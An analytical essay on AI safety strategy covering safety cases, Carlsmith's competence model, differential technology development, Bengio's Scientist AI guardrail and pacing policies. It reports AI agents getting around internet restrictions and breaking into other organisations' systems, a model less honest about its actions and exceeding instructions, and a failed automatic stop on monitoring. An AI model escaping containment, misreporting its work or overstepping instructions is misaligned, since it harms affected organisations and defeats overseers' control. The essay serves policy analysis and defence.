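Societies usually correct errors like these without a central plan. A firm that relies too heavily on bad AI loses customers to one that doesn't. Journalists expose failures, victims sue and voters punish governments. Nobody has to foresee the whole problem, because each person only has to respond to the part that affects them. Liebowitz and Margolis made the same argument about markets, saying that anyone who can fix an expensive mistake has a chance to profit by fixing it.

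This reply is strong when the harm is visible and limited and also hurts whoever causes it, as when a company's chatbot gives customers wrong information. Several AI companies even slowed down in 2026, despite racing each other, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. But we should expect such corrections to fail under several conditions.

One way unsafe outcomes can arise without anyone choosing them is that a problem grows faster than people can respond. If a government needs two years to pass a law, a problem that doubles every four years will grow by about 40% in that time, so the law will probably still be adequate. But a problem that doubles every four months will be 64 times as large. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap between the problem and the response could widen further.

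Corrections also fail when no one gains by acting alone, as on the overfished lake. The follower in the racing model would cut its precautions even if it saw the danger clearly. Better information does not help in that case and may make things worse.

People may also be unable to recognise the mistake. Anthropic could not tell whether some of its models had passed a threshold, even after long and expensive tests. A profession that had delegated most of its work to AI for a decade would find it even harder to judge whether that work was being done well.

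The first serious failure might be one that nobody can recover from. Markets and courts adjust after errors that leave most people alive and in control, but they could adjust little after a loss of control or a change that took away the means of protest.

Adjustment seems most likely to correct overreliance on AI in ordinary jobs, where employers notice bad work and can train new staff. It has a fair chance of limiting disempowerment in democracies if people react while governments still need their work and taxes. It is least likely to make a close race safe, because competitors may understand the danger and still have reason to continue, and the race may end before anyone can learn from the result.

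## Safety as a goal, a limit or one cost among others

A close race is unlikely to correct itself, so somebody has to plan for it and decide what role safety plays in the plan. Safety can be the goal, which planners try to make as likely as possible. It can be a limit that no step may breach, however large its benefits. Or it can be one cost that planners weigh against others, such as slower medical research.

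The best-known version of the goal view is Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome. An OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Differences between OK outcomes don't matter under the rule, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of catastrophe outweighs any other gain. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle.

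AI companies usually write safety into their policies as a limit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that such policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes, also needs them during development.

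Governments often weigh safety against other benefits. A speed limit of 20 km/h on every road would save many lives, but most people would find the journeys too slow.

### Whether to train a more capable model now

Suppose a company could train a more capable model now, in six months or in two years. Its safeguards are improving, but other developers are building more dangerous models. In the table, which uses invented figures, keeping control of AI is worth 100 points and every six months of delay reduces the benefits by 1.5 points. For simplicity, the risk from the company's own model is added to the risk from other developers' models.

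| Start of training | Risk from the company's own model | Risk from other developers | Total risk of losing control | Expected value, less the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% | 5% | 7% | 93 |
| In six months | 0.8% | 5.2% | 6% | 92.5 |
| In two years | 0.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 88.2 |

A planner whose only goal is safety waits two years, because the total risk is lowest then, even though the last 18 months reduce it by only 0.2 points. A planner who forbids any training run with a risk above 1% starts in six months, as soon as the limit allows. A planner who weighs the harms and benefits of waiting starts now, because waiting six months would do 1.5 points of harm and reduce the risk by only one point. If a six-month delay did 0.5 points of harm instead, this planner would also wait six months.

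A company that makes safety its goal may also have reason to hurry. If careless rivals were close behind, the risk from other developers might rise to 7% in six months and 9% in two years. The total risk would be lowest if the company trained now, but doing so would still break the 1% limit. Anthropic's old pledge to pause was a limit of this kind, and Anthropic's main argument for dropping it was about the total risk.

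Another weakness of limits is that small permitted risks add up. A company that kept the risk of disaster from each training run to 1% would have about a 40% chance of disaster over 50 runs, if the risks were independent. A limit on each step therefore needs to tighten over time or be part of a limit on the whole path.

In September 2026, Sean Heelan and Zvi disagreed about whether safety should be a limit on OpenAI's training or one cost among others. OpenAI had just paused training because one of its agents had got around its internet restrictions. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes Heelan's complaint that OpenAI assumed training must go ahead and only tried to minimise incidents. Heelan thought the company should train only if it could guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. Zvi answered that some expected damage is acceptable if OpenAI can afford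 to pay for it and does, but that damage with no upper bound may be a very different matter.

Zvi's distinction seems right. Weighing costs works well when victims can receive compensation and the company can learn from its mistakes, but badly for a permanent loss of control, after which neither would be possible. OpenAI has combined a limit with a weighing of costs in one statement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement of AI "unless and until it can be done safely", and added that the decision must also depend on informed democratic choices about benefits and risks.

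### How hard the problem is and how well people cope

Treating safety as a goal requires a way to estimate what makes it more likely. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) offers a simple model that separates what people can influence from what they can't.

The problem profile is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is. Examples include which training methods produce AI systems that scheme against their developers, how much performance developers lose by keeping a model's reasoning readable, and which errors in training lead to which kinds of misalignment. Nature determines these facts, and most are still unknown.

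The competence profile is the range of problem profiles that a civilisation would survive, either through victory or through costly non-failure. A more competent civilisation can survive harder versions of the problem. Humans have much more control over the competence profile than over the problem profile.

The chance of avoiding failure combines the two. For each possible difficulty, a planner multiplies the probability that the problem is that hard by the chance of coping if it is, and then adds up the results:

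P(avoiding failure) = Σ P(difficulty) × P(coping, given that difficulty)

The table gives an illustration with three levels of difficulty and invented figures.

| | Easy (40% likely) | Medium (40% likely) | Hard (20% likely) | Chance of avoiding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| Better at medium and hard | 95% | 80% | 30% | 76% |
| Perfect at easy | 100% | 60% | 10% | 66% |

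The sum starts at 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.64. Perfecting the easy case adds only two points, because people would nearly always cope with it anyway. Improving the other two adds 12 points, eight from the medium case and four from the hard one.

Planners who concentrate on the worst case can lower the overall chance of a safe outcome. If a civilisation raised its chance in the hard case from 10% to 30% by neglecting the medium case, and its chance there fell from 60% to 45%, its overall chance would drop from 64% to 62%. Carlsmith gives the example of researchers who insist on "provably safe" AI systems and so neglect less elegant methods that would help more. He recommends whatever improves competence most in expectation, which is different from trying to guarantee safety however hard the problem is.

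He also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and objects to approaches that amount to accepting death if it is. In the illustration, the hard case contributes only two percentage points of the 64% chance of success at the starting point, but it accounts for half of the 36% chance of failure.

### Keeping capability within the safety range

Carlsmith then asks what competence consists of. He starts with a single developer and treats the power of AI systems as a single scale. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI that it could build or deploy safely. The main task is to keep the frontier within the range, and three "security factors" determine whether the developer succeeds:

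- **Safety progress** extends the range. It includes better ways of shaping an AI system's motives, restricting what the system can do, and protecting the rest of the world against systems that misbehave.
- **Risk evaluation** establishes where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and forecasts where the next model will fall. It includes tests for dangerous abilities and better scientific understanding of AI.
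- **Capability restraint** slows, steers or stops development so that the frontier stays within the range. It includes a company's own caution, agreements between companies, limits on chips or money, and enforcement by governments.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that removes the slime safely and a weak torch for finding it, and they can stand still until they have cleared the way. The lamp represents safety progress, the torch represents risk evaluation, and standing still represents capability restraint.

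Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's frontier is at 50 and its safety range ends at 60. The frontier rises by four points a quarter and the end of the range by two, so the frontier reaches the end of the range after five quarters. The developer can avoid crossing it by doubling the rate of safety progress or halving the rate at which it builds more capable models. But if its tests are too optimistic and the range really ends at 56, the frontier reaches the end of the range after three quarters, when the developer thinks it has six months left.

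Building superintelligence safely therefore requires enough safety progress to bring superintelligence within the range, and enough restraint and accurate evaluation to avoid anything unsafe in the meantime. All three depend partly on what Carlsmith calls "backdrop capacity", the general health of a society, such as the quality of its institutions, science and public debate.

All three roles of safety appear in this model. The overall chance of avoiding failure is a goal, and the edge of the safety range is a limit on each step. Where that limit falls depends on how much risk counts as safe. Carlsmith leaves this open and says the model works with any standard, such as a fixed probability of failure. Somebody still has to choose the standard, which is hard to do without weighing costs.

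### What the model simplifies

One careful developer isn't enough when there are several. If five developers each had an independent 95% chance of staying within their safety range, the chance that all five did so would be about 77%. In practice the chances are not independent. Racing lowers them all, while shared research, common tests and enforced rules can raise them, as Carlsmith points out.

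Using a single scale also simplifies the problem. Carlsmith notes that capability has many dimensions, and that a developer able to build a system safely might still choose an unsafe way of building it. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026, illustrates both points. Zvi recounts that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to exceed its instructions. A developer comparing the two models on capability alone would have missed this.

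OpenAI has nevertheless suggested basing industry-wide limits largely on one number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Better models score lower, and a model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safeguards and human abilities improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Other tests would also help define the thresholds.

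According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could therefore let through a model that is dangerous because of better reasoning rather than better prediction. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published.

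The probabilities in Carlsmith's sum are also unknown, which makes the total unreliable. If the easy, medium and hard cases were 10%, 30% and 60% likely, the starting chance of avoiding failure would be about 34% instead of 64%. If they were 70%, 25% and 5% likely, it would be 82%.

Comparisons between options can be more reliable. In the illustration, improving the medium and hard cases by 20 points each is better than perfecting the easy case unless the easy case is more than 80% likely. Two people who disagree strongly about how hard alignment is could therefore still agree on what to do next, but only if they agree on how much each option would help, and the evidence for that is also thin.

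### When maximising safety means more coercion

If safety is the only goal, a planner might accept almost any means of achieving it. Carlsmith himself raises this problem by imagining a breakthrough that lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence, in a world where any such system could easily take over. People who planned mainly for this scenario might favour "highly coercive and centralized" global government, which would have many other drawbacks.

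Suppose the more competent civilisation in the earlier illustration could raise its chance of avoiding failure from 76% to 80% by creating a world authority that inspected every computer and imprisoned anyone who resisted. A planner who cared only about avoiding loss of control to AI would have to support it. A planner who also counted permanent dictatorship as failure would reject the authority if it had more than a 5% chance of becoming one, assuming the alternative carried no such risk. At 10%, the chance of avoiding both outcomes would be 80% × 90%, or 72%.

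Maxipok counts a permanent dictatorship as a failure if it drastically reduces humanity's potential. But fifty years of repression followed by recovery would still count as an OK outcome, so under maxipok even a tiny gain in safety could justify the repression.

Carlsmith's advice to look for the most valuable improvements, rather than prepare for the worst case regardless of the downsides, makes coercion less attractive in practice. Research and better tests probably help across many levels of difficulty in making AI safe, while a world police force would be most useful in extreme scenarios. But his advice doesn't rule out coercion if the benefits outweigh the harms.

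The objection therefore rules out making safety the only consideration, but a plan can still have safety as its main goal if it also limits the means used to achieve it. Such limits are especially important because the probabilities are uncertain. A government that wanted emergency powers could justify them by claiming that the hard case was 60% likely instead of 20%, and nobody could prove it wrong.

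### Safety cases as a condition for training

A limit on risk is of little use unless someone can tell whether a proposed step would exceed it. Other industries use safety cases for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In 2024, Anthropic thought that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible for AI, but that a safety case should be clear enough for others to check and should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

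A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof. A company that needs one has to stop unless it can show why its model is safe enough, whereas under ordinary testing it may go ahead if its tests find nothing alarming. This difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in Anthropic's biology tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so a safety case still depends on somebody's judgement of which risks are acceptable.

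OpenAI applied a similar condition in August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

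On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* turned this into a general principle. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation, because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

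The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the main technical requirements:

- **Alignment:** Developers should check that training doesn't reward cheating, and measure whether models recognise when they are being tested. The automated systems that grade a model should not see its written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its intentions there.
- **Containment:** Developers should use partly trained models to attack their own security and find its weak points before a later model does.
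- **Monitoring:** A live system should detect misbehaviour, alert a person on call and be able to pause the run.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes guidelines under which several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

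The incident that led to the pause eight days earlier shows why this last rule matters. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the expected automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

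The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not how a company uses or releases the finished model. Zvi calls them a good list to aim for but doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. Part of the difficulty is that a safety case has to show why the precautions a company has taken are enough, which a list of them does not do.

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October after an 11-day pause. It had used teams of agents to search for ways out of its research environment and had fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI itself judged the protections sufficient. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review and said they had not verified the company's repairs.

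By 18 November the company had extended the approach beyond training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases, and a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use and from there to public release. The company acknowledges this slows its releases. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

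Outside organisations now see some of the evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce will receive safety case documentation and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors can't read internal messages and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

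These changes go beyond stated intentions, because OpenAI has paused training and given up a release at some disadvantage to itself. Their weakness is that the people who decide whether a safety case is good enough work for the company that wants to train the model, so a competitor's progress gives them a reason to accept a weaker argument.

Altman and Brockman's November proposal would require all leading developers to show that their safeguards were adequate, so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind less cautious ones. InfoCom notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. On the same day, Dario Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

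## Choosing which technologies come first

A company that waits for adequate safeguards depends on somebody to build them. Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection exists by the time people need it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that one of the earliest examples was the Mohist school in ancient China. Its members tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and also spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

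Bostrom proposed the strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002) because he thought bans were unreliable. If a technology is feasible and very profitable, somebody will probably develop it. A single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be fatal. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned this into the principle that we should slow down technologies that raise the risk of existential catastrophe and speed up those that reduce it.

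Bostrom's pessimism about bans applied mainly to technologies that don't need rare materials or large factories. Advanced AI needs chips that only a few factories can make, so his pessimism applies less to AI than to many other technologies.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues extended the principle to innovation policy in general. They point out that most efforts at responsible innovation try to shape one technology at a time, although one technology can reduce the risks of another or be a safer replacement for it, as low-emission technologies are for fossil fuels. They suggest that these relationships between technologies could inform government research budgets, regulation and philanthropic funding.

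### How the order changes the risk

Bostrom gives the example of superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology. Advanced nanotechnology might let people build microscopic machines that copy themselves and destroy the biosphere. If it arrives first, people have to develop a defence without much help while the danger already exists. If superintelligence arrives first, it could help them develop one quickly. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

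Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of a nanotechnology disaster is 3% a year until a defence exists, and that developing that defence takes five years without superintelligence or four months with it. Suppose also that superintelligence carries a one-off risk of 20%.

| Order | Risk from nanotechnology | Risk from superintelligence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 1% | 20% | 21% |
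| Nanotechnology first | 14% | 20% | 31% |
| Nanotechnology first, with better alignment by the time superintelligence arrives | 14% | 5% | 18% |

The total risk is ten percentage points higher if nanotechnology comes before superintelligence. But the last row reverses this conclusion. Developing nanotechnology first would be safer if alignment research during the five-year wait reduced the risk from superintelligence below about 8%.

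In 2002 Bostrom thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and concluded that getting it early was desirable. The more recent proposals apply the same principle but mostly treat advanced AI as the danger to prepare for. Which technologies to speed up therefore depends heavily on how much delaying advanced AI would help.

### What each proposal would build

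In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler made an early proposal for developing advanced AI without building a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. He argued that AI could reach superhuman ability as a collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating documents or designing chips. One service could help develop new ones.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, made a more restrictive proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would allow tools that have only one or two of these. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent in one field, and a chatbot may answer questions on any subject but act only when instructed. Aguirre would use legal limits on computing power and strict liability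 for developers to prevent AGI and superintelligence from being built.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in 2023. He wants faster progress on technologies that make attacks harder, such as cleaner indoor air to stop epidemics, more secure software and better ways to check information online. He prefers defences that don't give a central authority much power. His original essay mainly proposed building such technologies, but in 2025 he also proposed legal liability for AI and, as a fallback, a way to slow the world's AI hardware temporarily.

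Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, would speed up three groups of AI applications:

- Tools for understanding the situation, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers.
- Tools for cooperation, such as systems that negotiate agreements or check that countries are keeping a treaty.
- Tools against particular dangers, such as automated alignment research, better information security and screening for dangerous viruses.

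Developers could speed up protective AI tools by collecting training data, writing tests for the relevant skills, making the tools easier to use and reserving computing power for them. This wouldn't require anyone to give up building any other technology. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes the programme as defensive acceleration specialised to AI.

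### A predictor without goals

The most detailed design for a different kind of AI is the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only actions would be to estimate probabilities. One component would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

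An ordinary language model learns to write what people would write, including their mistakes and lies. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence such as "this bridge is safe" as evidence that somebody made the claim. It would separately estimate whether the bridge is safe, taking into account why the author might have written the sentence.

This could make the system useful as a guardrail, a check on the actions of other AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares the odds of harm if an output goes ahead with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose an agent wants to run a command on a hospital's computers that would raise the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 3%. The command would roughly triple the odds, from 1:99 to 3:97. If the operator allows at most a doubling, the guardrail blocks the command.

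Bengio and colleagues also explain why a predictor of this kind should be unlikely to deceive people. Its training would never reward a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it, so it would not favour predictions that steer events. A dangerous predictor could still arise by accident, but it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required ten particular errors, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all ten would be one in ten billion. Training that did reward predictions for their results might select for that combination of errors.

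The real errors might share a cause, in which case they would not be independent. The paper's proof depends on assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are. It also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A guardrail could therefore work as designed and still let through a danger that nothing in its data indicated.

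The Scientist AI is meant to come before superintelligent agents, not necessarily to replace them forever. The 2025 paper suggests using it to investigate whether anyone can build such an agent safely, and acknowledges that people might eventually need a safe one to defend themselves against a rogue system.

### What exists in late 2026

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the Scientist AI. Its initial funding was $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero has since announced a joint commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. In July 2026, it also reported a donation of computing resources from Nvidia (LawZero 2026).

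LawZero has yet to demonstrate a working product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable account from November, reports that LawZero plans to do so in 2027. An essential part of the design is also unfinished. Before training, the system has to convert ordinary text into statements that separate what somebody claimed from what is true. The July 2026 paper specifies what this step must achieve but doesn't give a complete method for it.

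LawZero first wants to attach a guardrail to existing commercial models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. This is less ambitious than training a new system from scratch. The 2025 paper proposed making an early version by fine-tuning a current language model, which would be quicker but offer weaker assurances, because such a model has already learned to imitate people.

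Parts of the other proposals have existed for years. Biologists use AI to predict protein structures, and the social network X lets users add corrections to misleading posts. Companies also monitor their own agents, though OpenAI's failed automatic stop in September showed that detecting misbehaviour doesn't ensure it is stopped. The leading companies now sell general-purpose agents that can complete long tasks, so Aguirre's proposal would require them to withdraw or restrict existing products as well as not build new ones.

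### Whether anyone can change the order

All these proposals assume that deliberate effort can change which technologies arrive first. The main objection is commercial. Customers want AI that finishes a job, so an agent that books a trip is more useful to them than a tool that lists flights. A company that refused to build agents would lose business to one that built them. Even if somebody funded a protective tool, the money might only replace private investment that would have happened anyway.

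Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think some important applications, especially those that investors neglect, could arrive many months or even years earlier, though probably not decades. They also think a short-lived gain can be enough if it comes at the right time. Suppose that in 12 months AI will be able to help design a new virus, and that in 14 months a screening system will be ready that would stop people from making it. Speeding up the screening system by three months would make it ready a month before the AI capability.

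A few months also matter more when AI is improving quickly. At the pace METR measured, AI would go from completing tasks of one working week to tasks of almost two in three months.

This reply is convincing for individual applications but much less so for replacing agents with another kind of AI. As in Arthur's model, a small subsidy may come too late to help a rival. LawZero's $300 million is less than 1% of what SoftBank alone agreed to invest in OpenAI in 2025. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that rich companies often develop the dominant approaches, so competing with them can be very expensive. They suggest giving promising early alternatives a serious chance, but not continuing to fund those that would have succeeded by now if they were going to.

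The guardrail avoids some of this problem because it doesn't have to replace agents. Companies that deploy agents have a reason to buy guardrails that prevent expensive damage, so demand for guardrails could grow with demand for agents. The Scientist AI also relies on neural networks, so it can use existing chips and is less likely to lose the hardware lottery.

### Telling protection from danger

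Differential development also requires people to know which technologies are protective. An air filter is easy to classify because it does almost nothing to help an attacker, but software that reasons about many subjects is much harder to classify.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could use the Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or write propaganda. Somebody could also turn it into an agent by asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. The whole system would then behave as if it had goals, even though the Scientist AI itself would have none.

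Cooperation tools have similar problems. A system that can enforce a treaty might also help a small group seize power. Forethought warns that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others by making their threats more believable, or could lock in important decisions before anyone understands them well enough.

Supporters can reply that a technology is worth speeding up if it helps defenders more than attackers, even if it isn't harmless. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the Scientist AI to block any answers from the first that were too dangerous to release. But they add that technical measures can't solve the problem without laws and treaties.

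It seems better to judge particular uses than whole technologies. A model could help defenders if hospitals and software companies used it to find weaknesses, but it could also help attackers if its developer published the weights so that anyone could remove its restrictions. Planners therefore have to consider who will have access, which is harder to predict than what the technology can do.

### When protection brings danger closer

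Even a clearly protective technology can make matters worse if developing it also speeds up a dangerous one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases in which one technology tends to lead to another, because the first is a necessary step towards the second or makes it an obvious next project. For example, he worried that engineers might learn how to build brain-like AI from research into copying human brains in software, before anyone had completed a copy.

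Suppose funding makes a protective tool available six months sooner. If what its developers learn also brings the dangerous technology forward by four months, the tool's lead grows by only two months, and everyone working on other precautions has four months less. If the dangerous technology instead comes eight months sooner, the tool's lead shrinks by two months, and it would have been better not to fund the tool.

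Coupling varies greatly between the proposals. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that tools such as automated negotiators are far enough from core AI research to have little effect on its pace. Successful negotiators might attract investment to AI, but building them would also occupy people who might otherwise have worked on more powerful models. Methods for automating research are much more likely to help capability research too. For these methods, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose weighing the benefit of having the tool sooner against what people could have done with the extra time if AI had progressed more slowly.

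The Scientist AI has a serious coupling problem. According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that training one would take resources on the scale of today's leading models. Whoever trained it would have a very capable predictor, and somebody could use a fairly simple program to turn it into an agent. If building the predictor took three years and converting it took a month, the protective version might arrive only a month before the agent.

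LawZero's best reply is that an agent built this way could be safer than today's agents, because all planning and action would happen in separate code that people could inspect, and the guardrail would check every step. This is an advantage as long as the people running the system want to keep the guardrail, but it wouldn't stop someone who obtains the predictor from removing the guardrail.

Each more capable agent would also need a more capable guardrail, and a company whose agent was ready before its guardrail would be under pressure to release it anyway. Developers might be able to test a guardrail properly only once the new agent existed, so the guardrail could arrive after the agent even if work on it started early. Physical defences are less exposed to this problem, because filtered air protects people from a virus however capable its designer was.

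### What one actor can do alone

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up some technologies to slowing down others, largely because it needs less agreement. One team can build a useful tool for everyone without outside help, but a company that stops building agents can lose its customers and staff to competitors. Slowing down also gives companies a strong reason to resist if their products might be delayed, while most people have no reason to oppose a better forecasting system.

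| Proposal | What one actor can do | What requires agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for existential security | Fund, build and share most of the tools | Using the tools for treaties and negotiations |
| Defensive acceleration | Build and install many defences | Legal liability and any worldwide slowdown in AI hardware |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Develop it and apply it to one company's agents | Applying it to every developer's agents |
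| Scientist AI or other tools in place of agents | Offer them as alternatives | Persuading or forcing rivals to give up agents |

The proposals that one actor can carry out alone are therefore the easiest to start, but they don't stop the most dangerous work. For example, guardrails on nine companies' agents don't restrict a tenth company's agents. Aguirre's proposal would deal with that problem directly, but it would need enforceable rules in every country able to train such systems.

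An organisation can work on protective technology without waiting for that agreement, and the work might make agreement easier if it produces a useful alternative to agents or a reliable way to check a treaty. How much the work achieves depends on how much time there is before much more capable agents arrive. Bengio is not relying on the Scientist AI being ready in time; he also wants companies, governments and AI laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

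## How fast to go

Bengio wants developers to stop building ever more capable systems, Amodei has asked them to slow down, and others want to go as fast as possible. There are four main policies on pace:

- At full speed, developers build whatever they can.
- With steady slowing, development continues at a reduced rate, for example because governments tax data centres.
- With a pause, development stops at a chosen level of capability until people decide to resume it.
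- With a rising ceiling, capability also has a limit, but the limit goes up as safety improves.

The invented figures used earlier for Carlsmith's safety range show how these differ. Suppose a developer's most capable model is at 50 and the range ends at 60. At full speed, capability rises by four points each quarter, while safety research extends the range by two points. After three years the range ends at 84, or at 68 if safety research stalls after the first year.

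| Policy | Capability after three years | If safety keeps improving | If safety research stalls after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 98 | 14 points outside the range | 30 points outside |
| Half speed | 74 | 10 points inside | 6 points outside |
| Pause at 58 | 58 | 26 points inside | 10 points inside |
| Ceiling two points below the end of the range | 82, or 66 after a stall | 2 points inside | 2 points inside |

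Half speed is safe only as long as safety research keeps up. The pause is safe in both cases, but it gives up a lot of capability that people could have used safely. The ceiling does best here because it responds to what happens. Altman and Brockman's November proposal and *AI 2040: Plan A* both rely on such limits. However, if tests were four points too optimistic, as in the earlier example, a developer at the ceiling would be two points outside the range.

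### What delay buys and what it costs

The case for delay is that safety research takes time, and some of it can't begin until there is a capable model to study. Researchers can develop general methods on weaker systems, but they can't look for faults in a system that doesn't exist yet. A delay of a given length may therefore be worth more after such a model exists than before.

The case against delay is that waiting is also dangerous. Wars and engineered pandemics could do permanent damage in the meantime, and advanced AI might have helped prevent them. People also die of diseases it might have cured. And if rivals don't slow down, a careful developer that does may only let them take the lead.

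Suppose the risk of catastrophe from AI starts at 20% and falls by a quarter for each year of delay, while other dangers cost 0.5% a year. The chance of success after *n* years is then:

(1 − 0.2 × 0.75ⁿ) × 0.995ⁿ

The first bracket is the chance that AI goes well, and the second term is the chance that nothing else has gone badly wrong first.

| Years of delay | Chance of success if safety keeps improving | If safety research stalls after two years |
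|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 93% | 87% |
| 9 | 94% | 85% |
| 20 | 90% | 80% |

The chance of success is highest between eight and nine years. During the ninth year, the risk from AI falls from 2% to 1.5%, which barely offsets the other dangers, and each further year does more harm than good.

If safety research stalls after two years, the risk from AI stays at about 11% and there is no reason to wait longer, unless people expect the research to recover. A planner who had committed to a nine-year delay would lose about three percentage points by keeping to it, while one who had refused to wait at all would have lost eight. So it makes sense to start with some delay and decide each year whether to extend it, instead of fixing the date in advance.

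Rivals change the answer much more. If careless competitors raised the other dangers from 0.5% to 5% a year, the best delay would be only about one year and would improve the chance of success from 80% to just 81%. The case for a long delay therefore depends on other developers slowing down too.

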